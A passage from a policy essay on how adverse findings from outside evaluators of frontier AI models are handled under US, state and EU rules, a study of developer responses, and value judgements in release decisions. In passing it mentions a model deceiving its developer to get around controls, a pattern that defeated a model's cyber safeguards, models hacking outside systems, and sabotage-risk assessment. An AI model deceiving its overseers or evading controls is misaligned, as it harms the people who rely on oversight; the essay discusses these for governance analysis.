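Some critics think the arrangement has more force than its text suggests. Marcus (2026) argues in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the administration is regulating AI after all, through a secret framework for deciding which frontier models developers can release. The government handed over 132 pages after a records request and a lawsuit by the advocacy group Protect Democracy, but Marcus says they revealed the framework only "very partly".

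The order's text is strong evidence against a formal licensing scheme. But a developer might treat a request from the NSA as an instruction, and the public would have no way to know if it had. Secrecy serves a good purpose, since a published list of what a model can attack would help attackers. But it also means that an adverse finding, and any response to it, may leave no public record.

### Three state laws

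California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first of the three state laws. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the act's first year, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California implements it will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

The act makes large frontier developers publish a safety framework and explain how they use outside assessors, but doesn't require them to use any. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The definition mostly concerns harm that has already happened, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, unless it does so in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. The hospital prompt that the assessor found therefore wouldn't have counted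 as a reportable incident. The developer would have to report only if something like it happened outside the test.

An adverse finding could still help the state enforce the act. A large developer breaks the act if it fails to follow its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. If a developer promised in its framework to hold back any model that gives serious help with cyberattacks, but released one anyway, the assessor's report would be good evidence of a violation, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

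The weakness is that the developer writes the framework and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that expected bad results could lower its promises first. Having to do so in public is some deterrent, but a weaker one than a threshold the developer couldn't move.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires faster reporting. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. The fine alone is therefore unlikely to decide whether a company delays a major release, though the embarrassment of a lawsuit might.

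Illinois goes furthest in requiring assessment. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. According to the Transparency Coalition, the act also requires developers to publish a framework, update it every year, and produce a report before deploying each new or modified frontier model. It sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the audit results.

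An annual audit is better suited to checking a company's procedures than its models. METR examined three successive Anthropic models between February and September 2026, so an annual auditor would often be reporting on a model that customers had stopped using. If the auditor found that a company had skipped a test before a release in March, it would be too late to run the test before that release, but the company would know that the next auditor would ask about it. California and Virginia have passed laws about auditors, but these laws do nothing to make developers act on what auditors find.

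### The European code

The European Union comes closest to giving an outsider the power to stop a model. Its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) helps developers show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025, but developers that don't sign must still comply with the act by other means.

Signatories commit to having qualified, independent outside evaluators test their most capable models. The code's criteria for evaluators cover:

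- expertise in the kind of risk they are testing for, and skill and experience in evaluating models;
- adequate information security;
- an agreement to protect commercial secrets, if they need access to them.

A developer can go without outside evaluators if the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a model that has already been through the process. It can also go without them if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. In that case, it has to treat the missing evaluation as a source of additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

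Both exemptions are reasonable, but both could cover many of the cases the rule is meant for. Repeating a full evaluation for every small update would be wasteful, but the developer itself compares the two models. Assessors are also so scarce that developers will often be genuinely unable to find one. Requiring developers to count a missing review as uncertainty is a good idea, because the lack of a review then shouldn't make a model look safer. However, an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the developer had done this.

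The code also protects some researchers who study a model after its release. A developer's disclosure procedure normally may not let it delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of a finding, although it can ask for longer if publication would make the danger materially worse. That gives the developer about six weeks to fix the hospital prompt before publication. The vetoes METR accepted in its March and May reviews had no time limit. METR (2025) has drafted a template safety framework that draws on the code and covers outside assessors, serious incidents and updates to the developer's reports.

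Developers send a report on each model, including any outside evaluators' reports, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, so officials may first read about the hospital prompt on the day of release.

After an adverse finding, the Commission can use the AI Act to demand information, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. If the evaluation gives it serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can ask the developer for further safeguards. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion.

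These powers have been enforceable only since 2 August 2026. Using them requires an official to decide that a technical finding justifies intervention, and the office needs staff who can defend that decision against a company that knows its model far better than they do.

### Bills in Congress

No federal statute fills the gaps in the American rules. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would come closest to a licensing system. It would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme before deploying a system, and would fine those that deployed without complying at least $1 million a day. The fines for a month would be at least thirty times New York's maximum for a first violation.

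Other proposals concern who would assess AI systems. Representatives Jacobs and Beyer have been drafting their plan for government audits, and Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that OpenAI is backing a measure called FRONTIER. The same article describes talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. It warns that there is little agreement about which risks matter most or how they might arise, which makes it difficult to define an adverse finding in a statute.

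Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. The president has resisted calls for new AI rules, so the accord may remain the main federal policy for some time.

### Anthropic's Trust

Companies can also bind themselves. Anthropic's rules let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review. Anthropic created the Trust to elect part of its board, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company.

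This is useful because management otherwise decides when to call in an assessor. If METR reported a serious flaw and Anthropic's executives disputed it, the Trust could ask another organisation to look at the same evidence, and the executives' opinion would no longer settle the dispute.

The Trust can request a review, but the reviewer would still have no power over the release. If executives ignored two bad reviews, the Trust's leverage would be its role in choosing directors, which is slow compared with a release schedule. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether how Anthropic admits independent evaluators will create meaningful oversight. For the hospital prompt, that would depend on whether the trustees heard about it within ten days and whether the directors they had chosen were willing to delay the release.

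### What companies have done with bad news

The best evidence on how developers respond to outsiders is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler published on 18 November 2026. They collected reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and looked for public evidence that a company or government had acted on the findings.

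| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | 211 (19% of all findings) |
| Adverse findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of these 179, no specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86.0%) |
| Of the 211 adverse findings, some documented uptake in policy | 40 (19%) |
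| Of these 40, binding action | 1 |

Only 25 of the 179 more serious findings therefore had a public response that met the study's standard.

#### How they coded the findings

Casper and colleagues started with individual findings instead of whole reports, since one report can contain both good and bad news. A finding counted as adverse if it passed three tests. It had to be empirical, which excluded general worries about AI. It had to concern an identifiable model or developer, so that somebody could respond. And the behaviour it described had to be a credible safety hazard under frontier developers' own public safety frameworks.

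The last test was a shrewd choice, because a developer can't easily say that a critic cares about the wrong risks when the industry's own frameworks list them. But it also leaves a lot out. Safety frameworks concentrate on catastrophes, so a finding that a model gives worse medical advice to people who write badly might be important to patients and still not count.

The study then applied criteria for significant risk that it had fixed in advance, and 179 of the 211 findings met them. Fixing the criteria in advance matters because researchers who choose them after seeing the responses can, even unintentionally, choose the ones that give the most striking percentage.

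A company's response counted if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. A blog post thanking an assessor for valuable feedback wouldn't count, nor would a safer model released three months later without mention of the assessor.

The British institute found a single pattern that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards on malicious cyber requests. This is the kind of finding that counts as adverse under these definitions, because a test of a named model showed a hazard that OpenAI's own framework covers. METR's May review showed that Anthropic's staff survey was poor evidence, but it didn't find that the model was dangerous, so it probably wouldn't count as adverse. Anthropic's correction of the miscounted answer wouldn't count as a mitigation either,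 because it changed a report rather than a model. The 86.0% therefore covers only responses to dangers that assessors found in models. Developers may respond faster to criticism of their arguments, which they can sometimes address by writing a new sentence.

#### Fixes that nobody announced

The main objection to the study is that a developer may fix a problem without announcing the fix or crediting the person who found it, and the study would count this as no response.

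Developers have ordinary reasons to fix a flaw without publicly acknowledging the assessor's finding. A company may include dozens of repairs in its next model without listing them. It may have already found the flaw itself, so crediting the assessor would be misleading. Its lawyers may object to a public statement that a product had been dangerous. And a detailed description of a repaired jailbreak could help someone attack a rival's model that still has the same weakness.

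There is also good evidence that developers fix problems without publicizing the fixes. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes found safety problems before release and that developers then fixed them. In METR's sabotage pilot, Anthropic dealt with more than 11 of the original issues before the review appeared, which readers know only because METR mentioned the earlier count. When a review works this well, a problem may be fixed before any finding is published, so published findings will tend to contain more of the problems that developers didn't fix.

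Silent fixes would have to be very common to reverse the result, though. For half of the 179 findings to have led to a real fix, developers must have made unannounced or unattributed fixes for 65 (42%) of the 154 that lack a public response. For three quarters, they must have done so for 110 (71%). Either is possible, and nobody outside the companies knows the true rate.

Several smaller problems also make the record look worse than it may be:

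- A developer might publish a careful explanation of why a finding is wrong. That is a proper response, and in some cases the correct one, but it isn't a mitigation.
- A finding from late August 2026 had less than three months to produce a response before the study came out.
- Several findings can share one cause, so a single unannounced fix could account for more than one of the 154.
- Someone has to judge whether a response is "proportionate", and two careful people could disagree.

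The number of serious problems that developers have publicly and demonstrably solved, however, may be lower than 25, because the study counts a documented mitigation as a response whether or not it works. A company could announce a new filter that stops the hospital prompt in English but misses it in French. Unless someone tested the model again, the study would count the finding as answered.

#### What the count can still show

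The study concludes that there is limited *public* evidence that developers respond to serious warnings consistently, in a way that others can attribute and verify. It can't show that developers ignore 86% of these warnings, and it doesn't claim to. Its conclusion holds even if some developers repaired their models without telling anyone, because the people who use those models still can't find out whether they are safe.

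This matters for the claim that peer review can replace governance, because that claim relies on insurers, government buyers and courts to make developers act on a reviewer's findings. An insurer can privately ask a customer whether it has fixed a flaw, but has to rely on the answer. A hospital choosing between two models usually can't demand an answer. If 154 of 179 serious findings have no publicly reported outcome, most buyers can't tell which developers fix their flaws, and so can't reward them.

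The policy figures support the same conclusion. Governments took up about one adverse finding in five, 40 in all, and took no binding action on 39 of them. Defenders of governance by experts could fairly blame governments rather than review, but that reply weakens the claim that review can replace governance, because somebody still has to act on the reviews.

The study covers a period in which almost nobody had a duty to act. California's law came into force only in January 2026, and the Commission could enforce Europe's rules only in August, the study's last month. The accord and the laws in New York and Illinois came too late to affect the study. So the 86.0% mostly describes what happens when follow-up is voluntary. If a repeat of the count in 2028 found a much lower figure in Europe than elsewhere, that would be good evidence that the power to fine companies works.

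### Warnings from inside

Adverse findings can also come from a developer's own staff. Basu recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the White House accord, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Those staff presumably had better access than any outside assessor, and no dispute about redaction could have kept their evidence from the executives.

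Such warnings are easy to judge after the disaster. A large developer probably receives many a month, most of which come to nothing, and executives who stopped work for each one would never release a model. But the case suggests that better access and more skilled assessors won't be enough if the people who receive the finding are also the ones who most want to release the model.

The accord's board committee is meant to deal with this, since both the internal team and the outside auditor report to it. The committee would be more useful if the internal team could go to it without an executive's permission, and if it had to record its decisions. The accord leaves both matters to the companies. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* warns that when evaluation on the companies' terms becomes normal, it comes to serve a narrow purpose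 centred on the developer, as it would if the committee heard every warning and told nobody.

### A duty to reply

A modest rule would be enough to show whether developers are fixing problems silently or not fixing them. Canada already requires a department to answer its peer reviewers by saying what it will change, or why it won't. A frontier developer could have the same duty to any assessor that reports a serious hazard. Within 30 business days, for example, it would publish a response saying that it has fixed the problem, that it is still working on it, or why it disagrees.

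The developer's answer needn't reveal how the attack works. A criminal would learn very little from "An assessor found a way around our cyber safeguards, and we changed them on 4 March." For the few findings where even this would be dangerous, the developer could reply to a government office and publish later.

The assessor should then retest the model, since the assessor knows which tests it ran the first time and can try obvious variations. Retesting would take days rather than the weeks of the original review, so it would add little to the workload of the few available assessors. The developer would have to grant access again, and a developer with an unfinished repair would have the most reason to delay.

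A duty to reply wouldn't force a developer to fix anything. In the hospital case, the developer could reply that it had weighed the danger against the model's benefits and decided to release it. The assessor might know better than anyone how well the attack worked, but would still have no special right to overrule that decision.

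## Which parts of a release decision are not technical?

An assessor and a developer may agree on every technical question, including which tests to trust and how likely a disaster is. They can still disagree about whether to release the model, without either of them having made a mistake.

### One estimate, two decisions

A simple way to decide is to compare what a release would gain with what it might cost. Let *B* be the benefit, *L* the loss if there is a disaster, and *p* the chance of a disaster. The expected loss is *p* × *L*, so release is favoured when

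*B* > *p* × *L*, which is the same as *p* < *B* / *L*.

The ratio *B*/*L* is therefore the highest risk the decider will accept. Suppose the benefit is 1 and all the experts agree that *p* is 0.1%. One decider thinks a disaster would be 500 times as bad as the benefit is good, and another thinks 5,000 times as bad.

| | First decider | Second decider |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 500 | 5,000 |
| Highest acceptable risk | 0.2% | 0.02% |
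| Expected loss when *p* is 0.1% | 0.5 | 5 |
| Decision | Release | Withhold |

Part of *L* is factual, since experts can estimate how many people an attack would kill. But they have no special way to weigh those deaths against benefits such as faster medical research. The two deciders could accept the same death toll and still choose different values of *L*.

Better evidence would end the disagreement only if it moved *p* a long way, to below 0.02%, where both deciders release, or above 0.2%, where both withhold. So the experts could fairly reply that some cases are clear under any reasonable values. Most routine chatbot updates are probably clear cases, and so is a model that would let any amateur build a biological weapon.

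But somebody has to decide which values of *L* are reasonable. If sensible people's values ranged from 100 to 100,000, their limits would range from 1% down to 0.001%, and many more cases would be unclear. Unclear cases are also the ones where people most want an outside opinion.

### What the formula leaves out

Adding up everyone's gains and losses conceals who bears the risk. Suppose a release would bring a total benefit of 1, with 0.6 going to the developer and 0.4 to everyone else. A disaster would cause a total loss of 5,000, but the developer would go bankrupt after losing 10. Considering only its own interests, the developer would accept a risk of disaster of up to 0.6/10, or 6%. Everyone else would accept up to 0.4/4,990, or about 0.008%. The developer's limit is roughly 750 times as high, even though everyone agrees on the size of the disaster.

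Whether people have consented to a risk matters separately from how likely the harm is. A surgeon may perform an operation with a 0.1% risk of death if the patient agrees to it, but not if the patient refuses. Most people whom a frontier model could harm have never agreed to the risk, and many don't use the model. A developer can't ask each of them, and even if it could, requiring everyone's consent would let one person block any release. Elected governments can decide on people's behalf, though this is an imperfect substitute for asking everyone.

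A system's purpose affects what should count as a benefit. A secret police force would benefit from software that reliably identifies protesters, but that is no reason to release it. Canada's proposed ban on some predictive policing follows similar reasoning.

Reversibility matters because the formula compares releasing a model now with never releasing it, and the developer could also wait. Suppose the 0.1% risk comes entirely from one possible flaw. The model has a 10% chance of having the flaw, and the flaw, if present, has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. For the first decider, releasing now is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If a month of testing would certainly reveal the flaw and the delay would reduce the benefit by a tenth, waiting is worth at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Even the decider who would release the model should therefore test first. A developer that can withdraw a model loses less by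 releasing it early than one that publishes the weights, since nobody can recall every copy.

Experts can do much of this calculation and say whether a release is reversible, but they can't say who has the authority to choose *L* for everyone else. A developer that settles on 500 may have chosen better than a legislature would. But voters can replace a legislature, and people who disagree with the developer's choice usually have no such remedy.

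### Values inside the estimate

So far, *p* has been a purely technical number, but Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists can't easily keep values out of their work. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept one, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should be very sure before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but could accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound on weaker evidence.

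Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question. The same issue arises with the 50% cut-off in Anthropic's staff survey, which might be adequate for a claim about belt buckles but not for one about catastrophe. The option below 1% that METR proposed was a technical improvement, but it also involved a judgement about how serious a mistake would be.

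The philosopher Carl Hempel called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) uses the example of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, to argue that scientists take this risk before they reach a conclusion, when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results.

Choosing a method includes setting a standard for statistical significance. If the standard is strict, toxicologists will miss real harms more often, and regulators may protect the public too little. If it is lax, toxicologists will find more harms that aren't there, and industry may pay for unnecessary rules. Using more animals reduces both errors, but a two-year cancer study with only 200 rats cost roughly $3 million in the 1990s.

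Classifying the data was just as difficult. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats exposed to dioxin, which became central to regulating the chemical. Pathologists examined the same slides of the female rats' livers for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 used a new set of standards but still disagreed so much that they settled the classifications by majority vote. The new count led Maine to relax its rules.

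The more borderline growths a pathologist calls cancerous rather than harmless, the more dangerous dioxin will look. Keeping the doses secret from the pathologists would normally help, because their habits would then affect all the groups equally. It couldn't fully work in this case because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, so an expert could tell which slides came from those rats.

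The interpretation of the rat study depended on whether dioxin has a safe dose. No dose group had more than about 50 female rats, too few to detect a 1% rise in cancer, so the lowest dose could have looked safe when it wasn't. But the tumours at higher doses may have resulted from liver damage, which low enough doses probably don't cause. Both views were plausible, and countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that didn't.

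Assessors of AI models also have to classify borderline cases. Suppose a doctor reviews 300 answers from a health chatbot and finds six clearly dangerous and 12 borderline. The failure rate is 2% if the borderline answers count as safe and 6% if they count as dangerous. If the health service will accept at most 4%, the doctor's classification of the borderline answers determines whether the chatbot can be released.

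Douglas thinks values have a legitimate role in deciding how much evidence to demand, but only when a mistake is a real possibility and would have foreseeable effects outside science. Research on the properties of atom beams, for example, probably doesn't need them. Douglas doesn't think values can replace evidence, since wanting a claim to be true is no reason to believe it.

### Can experts simply report the odds?

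The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is, and whoever has to act can decide whether that is probable enough. More recently, Gregor Betz has similarly argued that scientists can qualify their claims until hardly any doubt remains about them, and then they don't need to weigh the consequences of being wrong.

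This works well for the last step of a release decision. When *p* is 0.1% and the benefit is 1, the two sides balance at a loss of 1,000. An assessor could therefore report that release is favoured only if a disaster would be less than 1,000 times as bad as the benefit is good. Both deciders could use that report without the assessor taking a side between them.

Rudner had anticipated this objection, and answered that reporting a probability of *p* means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is *p*. That answer seems hasty, since a weather forecaster can think rain 30% likely without accepting a hypothesis about that probability. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends its conclusion for people who advise governments. Steele's case rests partly on the form in which advisers have to communicate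 their results.

Suppose a reviewer thinks the risk is between 0.03% and 0.3% but has to call it either "very low" or "low". Neither phrase expresses that range exactly, so the reviewer has to round up or down, and it makes sense to consider which mistake would be worse.

Reporting a range avoids the rounding, but a range wide enough to be safe may be useless. If an assessor can honestly say only that *p* is between 0.01% and 1%, the range includes both deciders' limits, so it helps neither of them decide. The assessor can narrow it by making assumptions, but that brings back the choices the range was supposed to avoid.

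Douglas's more serious point is that decision-makers never see most of the choices made early in a study. An assessor can easily report the chatbot's failure rate both ways, as 2% and as 6%. But if a review involves ten such choices with two options each, there are 1,024 combinations, and nobody will read a report on all of them. Assessors should report the effect of the few choices that matter most, but they need some other way to handle the rest.

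### Settling the assumptions in advance

One way is to make the choices before anyone knows which result they will favour. *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) made this one of its main recommendations. The National Research Council produced the report after Congress asked for a study of how American agencies judged threats to public health.

The committee distinguished risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessment uses the available facts to work out how a hazard affects people's health. Risk management is deciding what to do about the hazard, which also involves engineering, economics and politics. A table of a chatbot's failure rates would be part of risk assessment, while the decision to release the chatbot would be part of risk management.

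The committee considered and rejected placing the scientists who assess risk and the officials who manage it in separate organizations. Moving the assessors wouldn't give them any more data, and would make them slower to respond to what regulators needed. The committee wanted a clear distinction between assessment and management, but with the people doing each talking to each other. D. Warner North, who had served on the committee, wrote ten years later in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) that practice had arguably gone too far in separating the two. An assessor who never speaks to the person making the decision may spend months refining a risk estimate that is already far below any limit that person would set.

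The committee also recognised that assessment involves policy choices, because assessors have to fill gaps in the data. It proposed "inference guidelines" that state in advance how to fill them. For example, a guideline might specify the mathematical model for estimating the effects of a small dose from experiments with large ones. All federal agencies would use the same guidelines, with exceptions when the scientific evidence justified them. Independent scientists would peer-review the most important assessments in a step before the decision and separate from it.

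Reviews of AI models could use guidelines like these. They could specify whether borderline answers count as dangerous, what to assume when a developer withholds information (the problem Shlegeris raised), and how to treat models whose scores are still rising when the testing budget runs out. An assessor who followed the guidelines couldn't choose an assumption after seeing whether it made the model look safe.

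Guidelines on what to assume when evidence is missing would also go out of date quickly. North complained that agencies had often kept their simple default assumptions even for major decisions, although the guidelines they worked under allowed them to use better evidence. This would be a much bigger problem in a field where the tests change every few months. Writing such a guideline is also a governance judgement, and developers currently make many of these choices themselves in their safety frameworks.

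Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and public policy, examined scientific advisers to American regulators in *The Fifth Branch* (1990). She argued that advisers make policy when they decide which questions are scientific and which are political, because that decision also determines who gets to answer them. For example, if an assessor called the choice of a 4% limit for the chatbot "clinical", patients would have no say in it. On her account, it is hard to treat the line between assessment and management as a purely technical matter, though she didn't conclude that agencies should do without advisers.

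### Questions that science can't answer

The opening example also assumed that experts could agree on *p*, but for rare disasters they may have no way to measure it. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg called questions "trans-scientific" if they can be asked of science but not answered by it.

One of Weinberg's examples is the effect of a small dose of radiation on mice. Experiments with large doses suggested that 150 millirems, close to the yearly dose that regulators then considered acceptable, might raise the mutation rate by half a per cent. Testing this directly would take about eight billion mice at the 95% confidence level, or 195 million at 60%.

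Engineers put the chance of a catastrophic accident at a nuclear reactor at around one in ten million per year. Nobody can run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years to check this estimate, so engineers list the ways an accident could happen and combine the failure rates of the parts involved. They can't prove that the list is complete.

Anthropic's argument about sabotage has the same structure and weakness. Anthropic examined eight pathways to disaster for Claude Opus 4.6, so the total omits any pathway that nobody had thought of. Direct evidence would be very hard to get, since showing that the risk from each release was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 similar releases without a disaster. An expert's estimate of *p* for a catastrophe is therefore partly an informed opinion, even if the expert has excellent access to the model.

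Weinberg also included predictions about what one person will do, such as Kennedy's guesses about Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis, and questions of value, such as which research deserves the most money. A letter also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, sent to the journal that published the essay, objected that the term mixed questions science can never answer with those it can't answer yet. This distinction is especially useful for AI. In June METR couldn't find the upper limit of Claude Mythos 5's abilities, and a harder set of tasks might have found it, but no set of tasks will show how many deaths would outweigh a faster cure.

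Weinberg wanted different procedures for different questions. Scientists should settle the questions that science can answer. When science cannot answer a factual question, the two sides should argue before a board that can question them, as they did in American hearings on reactor licences. When the dispute is about values, the decision should be political. The scientist's most important duty in such a debate is to say which questions science cannot answer. Experts find this hard when they have a position to defend. In the dispute over low doses of radiation, neither side would admit that the question was unanswerable.

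Engineers can sometimes make such a dispute unimportant. Critics attacked the permitted radiation dose near American nuclear plants until new reactors produced a hundredth of that dose or less, which let regulators lower the limit. Better safeguards could do the same for an AI model. If they reduced *p* from 0.1% to 0.001%, both deciders in the opening example would release the model without changing their minds about *L*, though both would still need a good reason to believe the lower number.

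### Who counts as a peer?

In *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993) think Weinberg's trans-science is too close to ordinary applied science, differing only in being larger or harder to carry out. They focus on problems where the facts are uncertain, people disagree about values, a lot is at stake and a decision can't wait. For these, they propose an "extended peer community", in which everyone with a stake in the issue helps judge the quality of the evidence.

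This gives affected people a much larger role than writing test cases. With a health chatbot, patients would also help decide whether the tests were good enough to rely on. Funtowicz and Ravetz argue that people who live with a problem notice its symptoms first and have the strongest reason to examine official reassurances. In their example of Lyme disease, local residents noticed a pattern in vague symptoms before doctors identified the illness.

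An obvious objection to including lay participants is that they lack theoretical knowledge and have interests of their own. Funtowicz and Ravetz reply that experts lack practical knowledge and have biases they don't notice. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks experts are neutral, but it doesn't show that adding a second biased group will improve a particular judgement.

Lay groups sometimes judge badly. Weinberg thought a democracy had to let the public into these debates, but he saw several drawbacks, including that an extremely unlikely accident can start to seem plausible once people discuss it often enough, and that political pressure can force a decision before scientists have finished their work. But he also partly credited public debate for the greater emphasis on safety in American reactors. Soviet engineers, who faced little public questioning, had long built pressurised water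 reactors without containment shells because they thought a serious accident was not credible.

In 2002, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans proposed a limit on lay participation in technical discussions. They accept that some people without formal qualifications are experts. After the Chernobyl accident, for instance, sheep farmers in the north of England understood local grazing in ways that government scientists did not. Collins and Evans want such people in the technical discussion because of what they know. Other citizens have no claim to join it just by being citizens, but they have an equal claim to take part in the political decision.

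This seems broadly right for a release decision. A nurse who answers patients' calls can help judge whether the chatbot's test cases are realistic, while someone chosen at random probably can't. Both have as much right as the developer's engineers to an opinion about *L*. But someone still has to decide whether a question is technical or political, and Jasanoff noticed advisers exercising that power.

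### Who has to prove what?

Even people who agree about the evidence and the loss can disagree about who should have to prove their case. Suppose experts think the risk is somewhere between 0.05% and 0.5%, and everyone accepts a limit of 0.2%. If the developer has to show that the risk is below the limit, the model can't be released, because the risk could be 0.5%. If critics have to show that the risk is above the limit, the model can be released, because the risk could be 0.05%.

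Funtowicz and Ravetz write that the burden of proof reflects a society's values, since it depends on whose harm the society most wants to prevent. Regulators can treat an industrial process as safe until someone proves it dangerous, or as dangerous until someone proves it safe, and they can't decide which to do by measuring the process.

A critic at ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, argues that evaluations put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree widely about how likely that is, so the critic thinks companies should have to prove that their research won't kill everyone. Evaluators instead assume that companies may continue, and look for evidence that a particular model is dangerous. The critic also thinks that evaluations draw money and talent away from campaigns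 for laws that would stop a dangerous model.

Evaluators don't deserve blame for who bears the burden of proving safety. Where no law requires a developer to show that its model is safe, the developer can release it without any evaluation, whether or not METR exists. Evaluators may even make a stricter law easier to pass, because legislators can require a kind of test that already exists.

But the critic is right that people may take a clean evaluation as proof of safety, even though the evaluators don't offer it as that. The British institute, for instance, says its evaluations aren't meant to designate any system "safe". If an official treats a lack of evidence of harm as evidence that there is no harm, critics have to prove that the system is harmful, though nobody decided that they should.

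Risk reports put part of the burden of proof back on the developer, since Anthropic has to make an argument that METR can criticise. But that burden has little force if failing to meet it has no consequences, and METR's criticism in May didn't oblige Anthropic to withdraw its model.

An absolute burden of proof would have the opposite problem. As Weinberg points out, no finite experiment can prove anything totally harmless, so a developer that had to rule out disaster completely could never release a model. Someone who wants a ban may intend that result. Anyone else who wants developers to carry the burden has to say how low the risk must be and how sure the developer must be of it. Whoever sets that standard also has to consider the people who would have benefited from the model, such as patients waiting for a treatment it might have helped to find.

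### The Mythos release

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos in 2026 involved both a technical finding and a choice about access. Mythos seemed able to find security flaws in software all over the world. Because of this concern, when Anthropic announced the model in April, it limited access to a small group of trusted partners, such as big technology companies and banks. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street banks about the model. On 2 June, Anthropic said that it had added another 150 organisations.

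| Question | What experts could find out | What someone had to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model dangerous? | Whether it finds serious flaws, and how reliably | How much danger justifies holding it back |
| Who gets it first? | Which organisations maintain widely used software or could repair theirs quickly | Whose systems to protect first, and whom to trust |
| When should access widen? | How many flaws the partners have fixed | When the remaining risk is low enough |
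| Who decides? | Who has the relevant skills | Whether the company, the government or someone else should have the final say |

The formula doesn't include restricted release, because that changes both the benefit and the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that full release of a model like this would have a benefit of 1 and a 0.1% risk of disaster, while restricted release would keep 0.4 of the benefit and cut the risk to 0.005%. For the decider who puts the loss at 500, full release is worth 0.5, restricted release 0.375 and no release 0. For the one who puts it at 5,000, full release is worth −4 and restricted release 0.15. The first decider would prefer full release, but both would prefer restricted release to no release.

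People with very different values could therefore probably agree that some restriction was justified. If a model can find serious flaws in software that everyone uses, it makes sense to give defenders access before attackers.

The choice of partners was much less clear. A bank with early access can repair its systems sooner than a bank without it, and may also learn to use the model sooner. People outside the group benefit when a partner fixes software they also use, but a small hospital gets no such benefit for a program that only it runs. Technical evidence can show where early access would prevent the most damage, but not whether to protect a large bank's customers before a small hospital's patients, or how much weight to give to fairness between competitors.

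Anthropic made these choices itself. It had lawful control of its own product, but the people at risk had not given it authority to choose whose systems to protect first. It also had business reasons both to widen access, which would bring in more revenue, and to limit it, since a serious attack would damage its reputation.

A public authority wouldn't necessarily choose better. On the day Anthropic widened access, President Trump signed the order that created voluntary government testing. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, told O'Brien that he welcomed the voluntary approach but worried about the vague rules for choosing the models to examine and the partners to get early access. He called giving the director of the National Security Agency so much discretion a "dangerous precedent", because the government could use that discretion against a company it was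 in conflict with. Anthropic was then in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract.

Published criteria would reduce this danger, whether the company or the government made the choice. They could, for example, give operators of hospitals and water systems priority over firms that mainly want a commercial advantage. Experts could then check whether each applicant met the criteria, and an organisation denied access could challenge the decision. Under the arrangements of June 2026, a hospital had no right to a reason if Anthropic turned it down.

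## Can a body of expert reviewers do a regulator's work?

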